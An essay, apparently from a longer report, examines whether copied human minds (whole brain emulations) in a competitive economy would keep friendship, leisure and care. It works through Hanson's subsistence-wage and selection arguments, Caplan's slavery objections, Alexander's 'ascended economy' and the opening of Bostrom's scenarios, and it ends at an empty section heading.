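# Would human psychology keep an economy of copied minds humane?

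## Copied minds, subsistence wages and how selection works

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a particular person's brain as software. Technicians would scan the brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model in which each part handles signals as the original did. If the scan and the model were good enough, the program would think, talk and work much as that person does. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a program an *em*, short for emulation, though he used the word "upload" in his earlier writing.

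An em would begin with the memories, affections and habits of a human adult. It would also be a file, and whoever controlled the file could save it, restore it, delete it or run a million copies at once. No human society has had such members, and forecasts of what a society of ems would value differ widely. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects poor and overworked but recognisably human people, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom has described futures without what he calls eudaemonic agents, minds that stay conscious and pursue worthwhile activities for their own sake. These forecasts rest on a prediction about wages in a world where employers can copy workers.

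### A human mind in a file

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish simulation, which only has to match its target's outputs, from emulation, which matches them by reproducing the target's internal causes at some chosen level of biophysical detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. An em's fondness for its friends would likewise come from the same mechanism that produced it in the original person. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) accordingly assumes that an em inherits the original person's traits and is then shaped by its own experiences.

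Nobody can yet build a working copy of a human mind. *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the research campus HHMI Janelia, Google and partners. But a fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and a human brain about 86 billion, and a map is not a running mind. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a viable emulation would have to include the wiring, some non-neuronal cells and hormones, accurate neural activity, and changes in wiring with use, and no existing model has all of these. The closest attempt at a human model, a 2024 effort at Fudan University, covered all 86 billion neurons, but its builders extrapolated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, and it ran at 1/120th of natural speed for about five minutes of biological time. *Building Brains on a Computer*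 still predicts the first human brain on a computer within "the next few decades". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on this goal.

The em is a useful thought experiment here because it starts with human psychology and changes only the economics. If any artificial mind could carry human decency into a competitive market, an em should be able to. The wage argument depends only on how ems behave, not on whether they feel anything. Whether the resulting economy is good or bad for ems does depend on their having experiences, which most of the authors grant for the sake of argument.

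### How pay falls to the cost of hardware

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes an uploaded contract lawyer who is asked whether she would agree to be copied if someone else paid for it. The original would keep her spouse, job and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. She is indifferent to whether more entities like her exist, so she asks only whether the copy's life would be worth living. She decides it would be, and agrees, if a contract lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of living. If the wage is well above that minimum, she should agree even if the copy starts out in debt for its hardware, since it can repay the loan and still live well enough.

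The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes the wage down a little. Copying stops when the wage falls to the lowest that she, or any other em lawyer who reasons this way, will accept. By then there are more lawyers than ever, but many of the earlier ones have lost their jobs, and a large share of those at work are copies of one woman.

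If hardware for one em rents for 10 a day and lawyers earn 100, whoever finances another copy can gain up to 90 a day. The margin shrinks to 40 at a wage of 50 and to 1 at a wage of 11, but there is still an incentive to add copies until the wage reaches 10. That is the em's *subsistence wage*, the pay that just covers the cost of staying in existence. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, adds that as copies multiply, they bid up the price of computing and bid down the wage, so the gap narrows from both sides.

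Hanson gave Gizmodo a fuller formula in words, which in symbols is

*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *e*

Here *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware, *T* the cost of training an em for the job, *n* the number of trained copies, and *e* the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. Copying makes the training cost per copy tiny. If training costs as much as ten years of hardware rent and is split among a million copies, each copy's share is about five minutes' rent. Copying also removes most of the extra pay for being clever or healthy, because the most skilled em is as easy to copy as any other, according to a passage of Hanson's book that the economist Bryan Caplan reproduces on Econlib.

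The derivation assumes, among other things, that copying is cheap and either legal or hard to stop. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argues that anything short of "global and draconian enforcement" would produce a huge black market, which is more a political judgement than an economic result. He also argues that his conclusions hold whether the copies are slaves, free workers or debtors. He conceded to Gizmodo that minimum-wage laws could hold pay up. Shulman allows that a state could regulate the market, but expects that doing so would put it at a large economic disadvantage in competition with other states.

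Ems must also fail to form a cartel. This is a substantial assumption, because a *lineage*, meaning all the copies descended from one scanned person or one saved state, is a natural cartel. Hanson expects some copy families to centralise the decision about how many copies to make, in order to control prices. A second lineage able to do the same work breaks the cartel.

Enough people must be willing to enter the market, though a small number may be enough. Hanson estimates in his book that with about 1,000 scanned humans and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages would lie within roughly a factor of four of hardware cost. Wages at four times hardware cost are some way above strict subsistence, and the difference matters for leisure. Finally, the ems must depend on their wages, since an em with capital can live on that instead.

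The wage argument is the least disputed part of the subject, and it applies beyond brain emulation. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a similar result for artificial general intelligence of any design, in which wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to reproduce human work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts the same for work whose results customers can measure, but predicts rising premiums for goods with proof of human origin. Wages need not fall steadily. In the growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first complement human labour and raise wages, and only later replace it. Caplan, who disputes much else in Hanson's forecast, wrote on Econlib that he too expects intelligent machines to earn only their subsistence.

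Human psychology could keep wages well above the cost of hardware, because copying stops at the lowest wage that a capable em (a copied mind) will accept. Hanson distinguishes a "values" limit from a "subsistence" limit. Wages reach the values limit when almost no capable em thinks another copy is worth making at the going rate. They reach the subsistence limit when cutting living standards further would reduce an em's productivity so much that it could not afford even the lower standard. Hanson grants that if today's values stayed constant, wages would stop at the values limit, since few people who would make productive ems would work for subsistence wages. But he expects the population's values to change, and wages to fall below that limit as a result.

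### Response, drift and selection

Suppose a tenth of the ems in some trade spend an hour each evening playing cards with old friends, and fifty years later almost none do. At least three histories could explain the change.

The players may have responded to hardship. Hardware became more expensive relative to pay, so they could no longer afford an hour at cards and gave up the game with regret. They would start again if their pay rose. Or their values may have drifted. After decades of work they no longer miss the game, and they would spend a raise on something else. *Value drift* here means any change in what a mind or lineage cares about through experience, learning or modification, whether or not the change helps it compete. The third possibility is that no player ever stopped, but employers made more copies of the ems that did not play, until the players were a tiny part of the trade.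 This is *selection*, in which a population changes because some members multiply more than others. It can happen without any individual changing.

Responses to hardship, drift and selection look alike from the outside, but they have different remedies. More money reverses a response to hardship. Running an old backup reverses drift, if someone kept one and is willing to run it. Neither does much about selection, because the card players still exist and still play cards but are now outnumbered. To restore their share, someone would have to change who gets copied.

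Hanson's 1994 argument uses all three in sequence. As wages drop, selection first acts on existing differences between people, and the few initial ems "with the most extreme values, willing to work for the lowest wages" quickly come to dominate. After that, selection needs new variants, so the pace depends on how fast minds can drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Lenders would speed this up, because they want their loans repaid and would look for capable people whose values are extreme or pliable. Hanson also mentions cruder methods, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, with reruns from the same starting point. He does not advocate them, and he suspects that ordinary human variety would make them unnecessary.

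Hanson expects selection to shape ems, though it has hardly shaped modern humans, because an em copy is ready for work at once and starts with all of its original's values. Human generations are slow compared with the rate at which the world now changes, and children take up only some of their parents' values. He predicts that selection among ems would favour the best long-term financial return for the lineage, counting investment in skills, new copies and leisure, rather than poverty or sheer numbers. Ems too reluctant to copy themselves would lose their share of wealth and population, and those that copied themselves for pleasure would multiply for a while and then lose out too. Selection would also remove consumption of "frills" that do not contribute proportionally to long-term productivity.

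### Choosing whom to scan

Before any copying starts, somebody decides whose brains to scan. *Replication Ethics* (2017) explains that the list could be short because scanning probably takes far more resources than copying. A small group of founders can therefore fill a very large number of places, which raises the question of how unusual those founders would be.

Suppose employers want the 700 people, out of a population of 7 billion, who score highest on one normally distributed trait, such as capacity for sustained work. They are choosing one person in ten million. The cut-off is about 5.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the chosen group averages about 5.4 above it. On a scale like IQ, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the group's average would be about 181.

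A second trait, say indifference to company, might correlate with the first at 0.2. Its expected shift is the correlation times the shift in the first trait, 0.2 × 5.4, or about 1.1 standard deviations. The 700 would be noticeably more solitary than other people on average, but they would vary almost as much as people in general do, and about one in seven would still be more sociable than the average human. Even very strong selection on one trait leaves much of human nature in place where the correlations are weak.

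These figures are roughly an upper bound. Nobody knows whether the normal curve still holds at the top one in ten million, and no test is perfect. If the test score correlates at 0.7 with the real capacity, the real shift is about 3.8 standard deviations. The bigger uncertainty is which trait the choosers would select for. Caplan asked on Econlib (2016) why ems would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics content to serve their employers without complaint. If he is right, docility is the selected trait, and it shifts by 5.4 standard deviations rather than the 1.1 it would shift if it were only correlated with the selected trait. In a later post on Econlib (2016), he added that the whole analysis depends on who gets emulated and that no standard academic theory covers it.

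Accident could matter as much as choice in determining which minds get copied. Hanson notes that many of the first ems might be cryonics patients, people frozen at death in the hope of later revival, if permission to dissect their brains is easier to get. If those early ems had a long enough head start, billions of copies of a few dozen of them might fill almost every kind of job, even though they would be unlikely to rank in the top 700 at anything.

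### Choosing which versions to copy

Choosing whom to scan draws on the variety that already exists among humans. Once ems exist, selection can also work on versions of the same person, such as a copy made on a good morning, one with better training, or one that a hard experience made more compliant. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson describes training a few minds intensely and then copying the very best trainees. Shulman imagines this on a larger scale, with experimenters putting thousands or millions of copies through different educational techniques, testing them, building the template for the next generation from the best performers and deleting the rest.

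Small advantages compound under such a regime. Suppose that one em in a million has a disposition that leads buyers to copy it 1 per cent more per round than its rivals. The ratio of ems with the disposition to ems without it then grows by a factor of 1.01 each round, and the two groups are equal in number after ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.01) rounds, or about 1,390. With a 10 per cent advantage, this takes about 145 rounds. The disposition stays rare for much of the process: at a 1 per cent advantage, only about one em in a thousand has it after 700 rounds.

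How long this takes depends on the length of a round. With human generations of 25 years, 1,390 rounds take about 35,000 years, which fits Hanson's remark that Darwinian change in human values is too slow to keep up with the modern world. If firms picked new templates once a week, the same change would take about 27 years, or less than three with the 10 per cent advantage.

The calculation also works in reverse. If all but one in a million ems have a scruple that puts them at a 1 per cent disadvantage each round, then after the same 1,390 rounds only half the population will have it, even if nobody decides to get rid of it.

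The formula behind these numbers leaves out luck, which can wipe out a variant while it has only a few copies. It also assumes that copies reliably keep the disposition they inherit. If experience makes more than about 1 per cent of them lose it in each round, a 1 per cent advantage cannot spread it, so ordinary value drift can hold back selection. But drift may be easy to limit. Shulman points out that copies could agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh ones started from the same saved state, which would leave very little time for values to diverge.

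### Firms, cultures and the price of an idle hour

Selection can work on organisations even when the minds inside them are identical. If two firms employ copies of the same em, and the one that gives no free evenings grows faster, evening work becomes more common even though the em has not changed. In his book, Hanson expects competition to remove unproductive practices faster than it does now. Shulman extends the point to states. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a government that forbids a profitable practice could soon face a much stronger neighbour that allows it. Selection among groups need not favour harshness, since a culture of trust could help a group win contracts. Hanson supposes that some copy families would be loyal and others would fight constantly, and that people might copy whole teams that work well together.

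The margin between pay and cost determines how much room there is for anything that does not win contracts. Suppose a full day's pay exactly covers a day's hardware rent, and an em spends 5 per cent of its day on music that adds nothing to its output. It earns only 95 per cent of its rent and is in debt by evening. In the previous calculation, a 5 per cent handicap would have meant a gradual decline over a few hundred rounds. With no margin, it means insolvency, and the em's lineage dies out however fond of music its members are.

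An em with savings of 100 days' rent could cover the shortfall for 2,000 days, and one with a property income equal to 5 per cent of its rent could cover it for good. So if two ems love music equally, the one with capital can keep making time for it. Pay above subsistence also helps, and if wages settled at two or three times hardware cost, ems would have time for a good deal besides work. But rivals can bid that margin away. Shulman argues that once competition has pushed wages down to subsistence, even a modest productivity advantage lets a new lineage outbid the others for hardware, and those who live on wages can then no longer afford to exist.

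Some leisure makes up for the working time it takes. An em that rests for 5 per cent of the day breaks even if the rest raises its output in the remaining hours by about 5.3 per cent, and Shulman cites evidence that fatigue and boredom make human productivity vary a great deal. So competition would probably preserve rest, but only as much as makes up for the lost work, and in whatever form restores a worker at the lowest cost. An evening with friends would have to do this at a lower cost than a nap, or than replacing the worker with a rested copy.

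### The question

An economy is *humane*, as the word is used here, if it leaves room for things that people value for their own sake, such as friendship, play, conscious enjoyment and care for the weak. A motive or habit is *human-derived* if a mind has it because it was copied from a human or trained on what humans produced. Ems, or copied human minds, would start with a full set of human-derived motives and habits. The question is whether these would be enough to keep their economy humane, would only help, or would make no difference.

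They are sufficient if an economy of free copying and open competition, founded by ems copied from ordinary humans, would stay humane with no other safeguard. They are helpful if starting with human minds makes a humane outcome more likely or slows its loss, but something else, such as property, law or a limit on copying, is still needed to restrain competition. They are irrelevant if competition leads to the same outcome whatever the founders cared about, so that their humanity affects only how long it takes to get there.

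## Hanson's forecast of the em economy

Hanson expects ems to stay recognisably human under open competition, without any special protection. *The Age of Em* uses the wage and selection arguments of his 1994 essay to describe an em society in detail, including its cooling pipes and swear words. *Book Review*, an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, reports that Hanson expects his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and to at least 10 per cent once he allows for the chance that they fail.

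The ems in the book make friends, fall in love, marry and pray. Hanson predicts this mainly because people who live this way tend to be good workers, and employers copy good workers. He does not rely on ems cherishing these things and defending them against the market. The humane parts of the forecast therefore depend on this way of life continuing to make ems productive.

### Work, copies and retirement

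The book's *Introduction* places the em era within the next hundred years or so. Most ems live in a few crowded cities and run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so an era of a year or two on the calendar feels to them like several millennia. Most live in virtual reality, free of intense hunger, cold, grime and illness. But with wages near subsistence, most can barely afford to exist, even though they work hard for half or more of their waking hours. Hanson suggests a working day of perhaps 12 hours, or 72 hours over six days. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he puts the average working week of men in the United States, France and Germany between about 1820 and 1850 at a similar 68 to 75 hours.

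Hanson expects most ems to descend from the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs. He calls all the copies of one person a clan (a lineage in this report) and expects each clan to go by a single name, such as "John". He compares lineage members to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. In his forecast, lineages raise money, are legally responsible for what their members do, and police members' conduct to protect a shared reputation. They also coach members, drawing on the experience of millions of near-identical people. Hanson expects ems to trust their lineage more than people now trust their families or an identical twin.

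Many copies would live only for hours. An em could split off a copy, which Hanson calls a *spur*, to do a short task and then end or retire to a far slower speed. He expects most ems at any moment to be spurs, and estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three, though the economy loses whatever the copy would have learned. Some of the saving could come from avoiding fatigue. In Alexander's example, a hospital gives one surgeon a full night's sleep, saves her in that state, and starts a fresh copy whenever the last one tires. Fatigue also affects how long a spur's task lasts. Hanson cites evidence that mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent per minute of work and recovers by 1 per cent per minute of rest, so an hour's work needs about six minutes' break, and many spurs would last about an hour.

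This system needs workers who do not mind ending. Hanson thinks an em would see the choice as "Do I want to remember this?" rather than as a choice about dying. Perhaps few people today would take it so calmly, but employers need only find and copy some who do. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, questions this and describes copies who are fully aware and have their own identities as a potentially huge source of conflict.

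Hanson expects employers in much of the economy to copy whole teams together. Team members would socialise mainly with one another and end or retire at the same time. Employers would prefer these closed teams because their output varies less. Because employers want consistent output, Hanson also predicts that an em who becomes depressed or lovesick may not get treatment. Its employer or lineage could instead go back to a version saved before the trouble began.

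Hanson expects ems to retire within a few subjective centuries, once they have adapted so thoroughly to their past that they can no longer keep up with younger minds. Retirement can be very cheap because a retired em can run slowly, and the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. In Alexander's example, hardware costs $100 a year at normal speed and an em has saved $10. At a thousandth of normal speed it needs 10 cents a year, which a 1 per cent return on its savings covers indefinitely. The retiree then experiences about a week every twenty years, and lives for as long as em civilisation stays stable.

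Hanson adds that most ems would remember plenty of recent leisure. This is not very reassuring because employers choose when to copy ems, which makes ems' memories a poor sample of how they spend their time. Alexander describes a firm that lets one em take a holiday every day, makes a thousand copies of it each morning, works them all for 24 hours and then deletes them. Every worker remembers a life of holidays, but the group works a thousand days for each day of holiday.

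### Why the ems still marry and pray

Hanson divides the human past into eras of foraging, farming and industry. He argues that strong social pressure turned foragers into farmers, who had heavier work, stricter religion and firmer marriages. That pressure has eased as industry has made people rich. He calls the present a "dreamtime" because wealth protects people from the consequences of behaviour that does not help them reproduce or compete. His most dramatic example is the low birth rate of rich countries. Ems in his forecast are poor and face hard competition, so he expects their culture to move back towards that of farmers. He thinks farmers' values resemble those of poor and conservative people today. Caplan objected on Econlib that income and conservatism are hardly correlated. Hanson answered that he had cited strong correlations between the wealth and culture of whole nations, and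 had explained the kind of conservatism he meant.

The comparison with farmers is inexact. Ems would have little contact with children, and they would have less interest in sex and less fear of death than people today. Their politics would be less democratic. Faster ems would have higher status and cost more to run, and one vote per em would work badly when ems run at very different speeds, so Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed.

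The table sets out the main human features that he expects to remain.

| What remains | Hanson's reason | What the reason rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage, religion, agreeableness, early rising | People with these traits are more productive | Correlations among workers today |
| Love and sex | The desires come with the copied brain, and help people to form working relationships | Inheritance from the original, and a judgement about usefulness |
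| Friendship within the team | Teams that keep to themselves vary less in output | Economics, given that workers want company |
| Loyalty to the lineage | Copies know one another well and share a reputation | Economics, and extrapolation from families |
| Moral outrage and charity | Ems dread the theft of their minds and rally to its victims | Human emotions applied to a new crime |
| Retirement | Slow running costs almost nothing | The price of hardware |

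Hanson's economic predictions, such as low wages, a few dominant lineages and the spread of spurs, are firmer than his predictions about temperament. The economic predictions depend only on cheap copying, competing employers and a few facts about ems, such as how willing they are to be copied. For temperament, Hanson lists smart, gritty, mindful, extraverted, conscientious and agreeable people as more productive, along with the married and the religious, and infers that ems will be like them.

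A correlation is enough for that inference while employers are choosing among existing people. If religious people happen to work harder, an employer who picks hard workers gets religious ones, even if their faith contributes nothing to the work. Once employers can choose among versions of the same em or alter its mind, they can keep the hard work and drop the faith, so the faith survives only if it causes some of the output. Marriage also depends on more than the brain. In Hanson's 1994 example, the lawyer's copy starts without her husband but inherits the wish for one.

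Hanson's list of productive traits does not include care for the weak, although agreeableness and cooperation come close. Slow retirees and biological humans, who are rich at first but no longer useful, would need that care most. In Hanson's account, they are protected mostly by property and law, and little by sympathy. He hopes that the institutions the strong use to keep peace among themselves would protect these groups too. Robbing humans would threaten the legal and financial system on which ems rely, and some ems would have personal ties to humans.

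Caplan calculated on Econlib that if each generation of ems has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations pass in one calendar year, the chance over that year is about 40 per cent. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope". In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a post on his blog Bet On It, Caplan argued that a humanlike psychology makes matters worse, because humanlike ems would develop a separate identity and the hostility between groups that often goes with one. Human-derived motives include resentment and tribal loyalty as well as affection. Caplan would feel safer among robot-like ems, and he believes employers would make that kind.

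### Caplan's docile slaves

As Hanson reports in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan expects most humans, and therefore their legal systems, to deny that ems are human. He predicts that the makers of the first ems, with no law or scruples to stop them, would follow their own interest in choosing which brains, and so which personalities, to copy and what situation the copies woke up in.

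Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that self-interest would lead owners to enslave ems, because the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that an owner cannot tell how much each could do. In his reply to Hanson, he gave the example of an owner who threatens to execute every slave whose output falls below the 90th percentile, and so has to execute 90 per cent of them. Copying solves this problem because the owner can make a few dozen copies of one em, give them life-or-death incentives, record what they achieve, and threaten to torture any later copy that achieves less.

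In *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, Caplan points out that an owner need not spend resources on frightening a slave who already obeys, which is why slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers". An owner of ems could choose obedient people to scan. Caplan concludes that ems would differ only modestly from other artificial intelligence, and that it is silly to discuss their love lives or their religion. On Econlib he estimated that at least 90 per cent of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong in that case.

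Hanson published several answers. Against the legal prediction, he points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would be volunteers who expected decent treatment, unless somebody killed people in order to scan them. He also argues that low wages leave little for a slaveholder to take. If an em earns 1 per cent more than its hardware costs, an owner who confiscates its pay gains only that 1 per cent, and loses money if guards or sullen work cost more.

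His longest answer, Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, reviews the economic literature on slavery. Owners used pain to control slaves' every movement mostly in simple work such as rowing, mining and picking cotton. They tended to leave slaves more freedom and some income when a job called for attention, judgement or a pleasant manner. In Overcoming Bias' *Oarsman Pay Parable*, he also notes that owners beat artisan and household slaves less than field slaves and paid them more. He expects em jobs to be complex, so he thinks full control would be inefficient for most of them. His literature review was quick, and Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called some of its historical statements simply wrong.

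Hanson found no data from slave markets on docility itself. Modern personality research treats docility as part of a trait called passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism and also with agreeableness and a lack of openness. Neurotic people are less productive, agreeable people are more productive in most jobs, and the effect of openness depends on the work, so employers have no strong reason to seek docile workers. Hanson also doubts that a moderate change in temperament would make ems unrecognisable. Workers in rich countries now accept far more open ranking and command on the job than foragers or farmers would have tolerated, yet people can still understand their ancestors by analogy with themselves.

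Hanson says he and Caplan agree that competition would select the most productive minds. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks Caplan to name any group of workers who are both robot-like and exceptionally productive, and says he found none in dozens of articles on what productive workers are like. Caplan's main example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly. Caplan dismisses the research on motivation because it covers workers who are free to quit. He says slave labourers in Soviet and Nazi camps produced little because the camps existed to crush enemies.

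Caplan is right that we can learn little from studies of free workers about workers who cannot leave. But the Soviet scientists are evidence that terror can make people do skilled work, and nobody chose them for docility. If terror works on ordinary people, an owner has less need of docile ones. A frightened scientist still has friends, a family and opinions about colleagues, so even an economy of slaves could be full of human personalities. That economy would be horrible, but Hanson's account of how ems think and form attachments could still be largely right.

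Hanson says that the best model for ems is the few hundred most productive people in the world today, and asks who believes that torture would make those people more productive. His own analogy has a weakness too, because billionaires and heads of state mostly choose their own projects and give orders to others. Their careers are weak evidence of who would be best at an hour-long task set by someone else, and the ability to command may be of no use in a spur.

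Hanson measures productivity as output per subjective minute, but an owner cares about output minus the cost of obtaining it. Suppose a docile em produces 5 per cent less than a spirited one but cuts supervision costs by an amount equal to 10 per cent of the spirited em's output. The owner would copy the docile em, even though the spirited one is more productive by Hanson's measure.

To test how much of the book depends on this dispute, Caplan checked 23 quotations from five random pages in the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology. He published the results in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions* and lowered his estimate of the error to 80 per cent. Hanson set aside four of the quotations as misread, unclear or a matter of wording, and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63 per cent. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's assumption that ems are robot-like. On Hanson's count,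 about a third of the claims therefore depend on the psychology of the people copied. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 19 quotations, scored by the two parties to the argument.

### How strong the link would have to be

Applying the earlier calculation, in which employers pick the top one person in ten million, to a humane trait such as fondness for company or concern for strangers makes the disagreement more definite. The table gives the results when employers select for output.

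| Correlation with output | Average shift, in standard deviations | Share of those chosen who have more of the trait than the average human |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +1.6 | 96% |
| +0.1 | +0.5 | 71% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.1 | −0.5 | 29% |
| −0.3 | −1.6 | 4% |
| −0.5 | −2.7 | 0.1% |

Caplan expects humane traits to vanish at this stage. For that to happen, their correlation with the quality employers select for would have to be around −0.5, which is strong for two personality traits. If employers select for output, nothing Hanson or Caplan cites suggests a correlation that strong. If they select for docility itself, the same figures apply to each trait's correlation with docility. Friendliness might even rise, since docile people tend to be agreeable, but independence of mind would probably collapse.

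Hanson's position assumes less, because correlations near zero leave human variety largely intact. But his evidence comes from ordinary workers, mostly near the middle of the range, and a correlation that is slightly positive there may be negative among the most extreme one in ten million. For example, a fondness for company might help an average salesman but distract an exceptional programmer. Small errors also matter a lot, since a change from +0.1 to −0.1 would turn sociable people from a clear majority of those chosen into a minority. Neither Hanson nor Caplan measures how friendship, play or care for strangers correlates with output at that extreme, let alone among workers who cannot quit.

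Hanson has the better case about whom to scan, because he cites research on what productive workers are like, while Caplan cites none for his claim that nearly all human personality would disappear. That research is much less reassuring about what happens after scanning. A correlation of −0.1 leaves plenty of sociable ems among the founders, but later selection can still reduce their share if sociability puts them at any disadvantage.

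### Alexander's machine economy

Alexander accepts most of Hanson's account of the early em era but worries about where it leads. He borrows from the philosopher Nick Land the idea of an *ascended economy*, which keeps growing after it has stopped serving anybody. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her children to football. Then the company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, which are cheaper. Banks that lend only to increase their own value replace the shareholders. The batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Each change raises efficiency, and the economy ends up vast, with no purpose outside itself.

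Alexander thinks ems would be an early stage of this process, because owners could go on removing whatever did not help with the work. Hanson allows for minor "tweaks" to em minds, one of which might greatly reduce the desire for sex and intimacy without reducing productivity. Alexander thinks this would happen almost at once, since some drugs already have a similar effect. He expects employers to keep all workers constantly on stimulants that have no bodily side effects, so that their attention could not drift. He also expects employers to take control of the brain's reward centres so that they could make any task feel satisfying. Researchers could develop such methods quickly by testing them on thousands of copies of the same person and reloading any copies they damaged. Alexander thinks the eventual workers would not fall in love at all.

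In *Alexander on Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that Alexander underrates how useful human traits are. He argues that these traits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to throw them out. Breaks raise productivity in ways that do not seem to depend much on a worker's motivation. Mind-wandering distracts workers from the task at hand but helps them notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships and handle office politics, and love and sex can help with relationships. Hanson uses Alexander as an example, since he writes long essays on top of a demanding job as a psychiatrist. Hanson doubts that drugs to suppress Alexander's sexuality and daydreaming would make him substantially more productive, and thinks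 many copies of him, much as he is, would be in demand in an em economy.

When a reader suggested on Econlib that engineers would keep the intellect and remove self-awareness, Hanson answered that no one knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out to do this while the rest kept working. That reply is persuasive as long as nobody knows how to separate the parts of a mind. In Overcoming Bias' *Can Human-Like Software Win?* he adds that human minds have so far competed at a disadvantage, because they run on brains while other software runs on hardware that improves much faster. An em would run on that faster-improving hardware too.

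But usefulness protects the time people spend on friendship and love, like rest, only until somebody finds a cheaper way to get the same result, and Hanson's scenario includes some such methods. Friendship makes a team work well, but once an employer has saved a team of friends, every later copy starts with that trust and needs no more evenings together to build it. A person may learn something by recovering from heartbreak, but reverting to a version saved last month is quicker.

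The incentive to look for such savings would be large. One reader of Hanson's reply imagined a modification that lets an em do the same work with 10 per cent less computing, and pointed out that its inventors could take over an industry and charge a licence fee on every wage in it. Hanson limits his claim to the early em era and says he offers no long-term assurances. This limit matters a great deal because that era lasts only a year or two by the calendar, but millennia for its inhabitants. Ignorance about brains protects human traits at the start, but many fast, well-motivated researchers would be working to end that ignorance.

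### Whether such lives are good

Hanson writes that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em". He expects them to be more grateful for existing than people are now, because they love their work and most of them remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for. They live in beautiful surroundings without physical hardship. Their poverty does not carry the usual shame, because nearly everyone around them is equally poor. He adds that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few centuries ago, have lived near subsistence. Caplan replied that no middle-class parent would be comforted to hear this about their child's future.

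Hanson thinks that new habits and attitudes come less from moral progress than people suppose, and more from adapting to new conditions. Foragers would have disliked much about farmers, and farmers would have disliked much about us, so he says we should expect our descendants to offend us too. He advises readers to look at the em world first as its typical residents would see it, and to listen to their criticisms of our world. He grants that someone who still rejects that future may be staying true to their core values.

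When Alexander complained that ems would have nothing in their lives but work, Hanson accused him of finding value only in leisure. Most of the people we admire are workaholics, he argued, so it would be strange to see no value in ems who resemble them. This is a fair answer to the view that a life of hard work is worthless, since work can be absorbing, sociable and worth doing for its own sake. But it doesn't address Alexander's larger worry about ems whose employers have removed their capacity to care about anything but work.

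Alexander also rejects the argument from history. It infuriates him when people approve in advance of whatever their descendants will value, because they usually picture values only slightly more progressive than their own. He admits that his values are provincial and arbitrary, but he intends to defend them. He concedes that a utilitarian would find it hard to object to a world where everyone is happy to work eighteen hours a day.

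The history of moral change supports less than Hanson needs. If farmers' values spread because they suited farming, that does not make them better than foragers' values. Likewise, em values would not be better than ours just because they spread by suiting the hardware market. The argument is some reason to be less sure that present values are right, but it is no reason to prefer em values.

The ems' own approval is weak evidence too, because employers would have selected for it. Suppose only one person in 100,000 would find an em's life worth living. Among 7 billion people that is still 70,000 candidates, and Hanson's economy needs about a thousand. A survey of the ems would show almost universal contentment with a life that nearly every human would refuse. Their contentment could be real, and anyone who cares about welfare should count it in favour of their world. But the survey would leave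 out everyone the employers passed over, and it could not show whether the things those people would have missed as ems were worth keeping.

Hanson separates forecasting the em economy from evaluating it more carefully than some of his readers do. He says he mainly tries to foresee what will be, not what should be, and claims less expertise on how valuable the em world is than on what would happen in it. A reader can therefore accept all his forecasts about wages, spurs and lineages and still conclude that people who can prevent such an economy should do so.

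## Bostrom's two scenarios in which valued activities disappear

Hanson's forecast stops at the early em era. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, sets no end date and describes two outcomes that competition among copied minds could lead to if nobody steers it. In one, people hand over so many mental functions to specialised software that no conscious person remains. In the other, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work.

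Bostrom offers the two scenarios as possibilities, not predictions. He thinks they should weaken what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution has brought progress and will go on doing so. One of his objections to this view is that past progress may have been luck. If life died out on 99.9 per cent of planets before intelligent observers evolved, every observer would still live on one of the exceptions and look back on a long record of success. He also objects that even reliable progress can stop when conditions change, and the two scenarios develop this point. He says we have no strong reason to think either that competition leads to such outcomes by default or that it doesn't.

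### Outsourcing the mind

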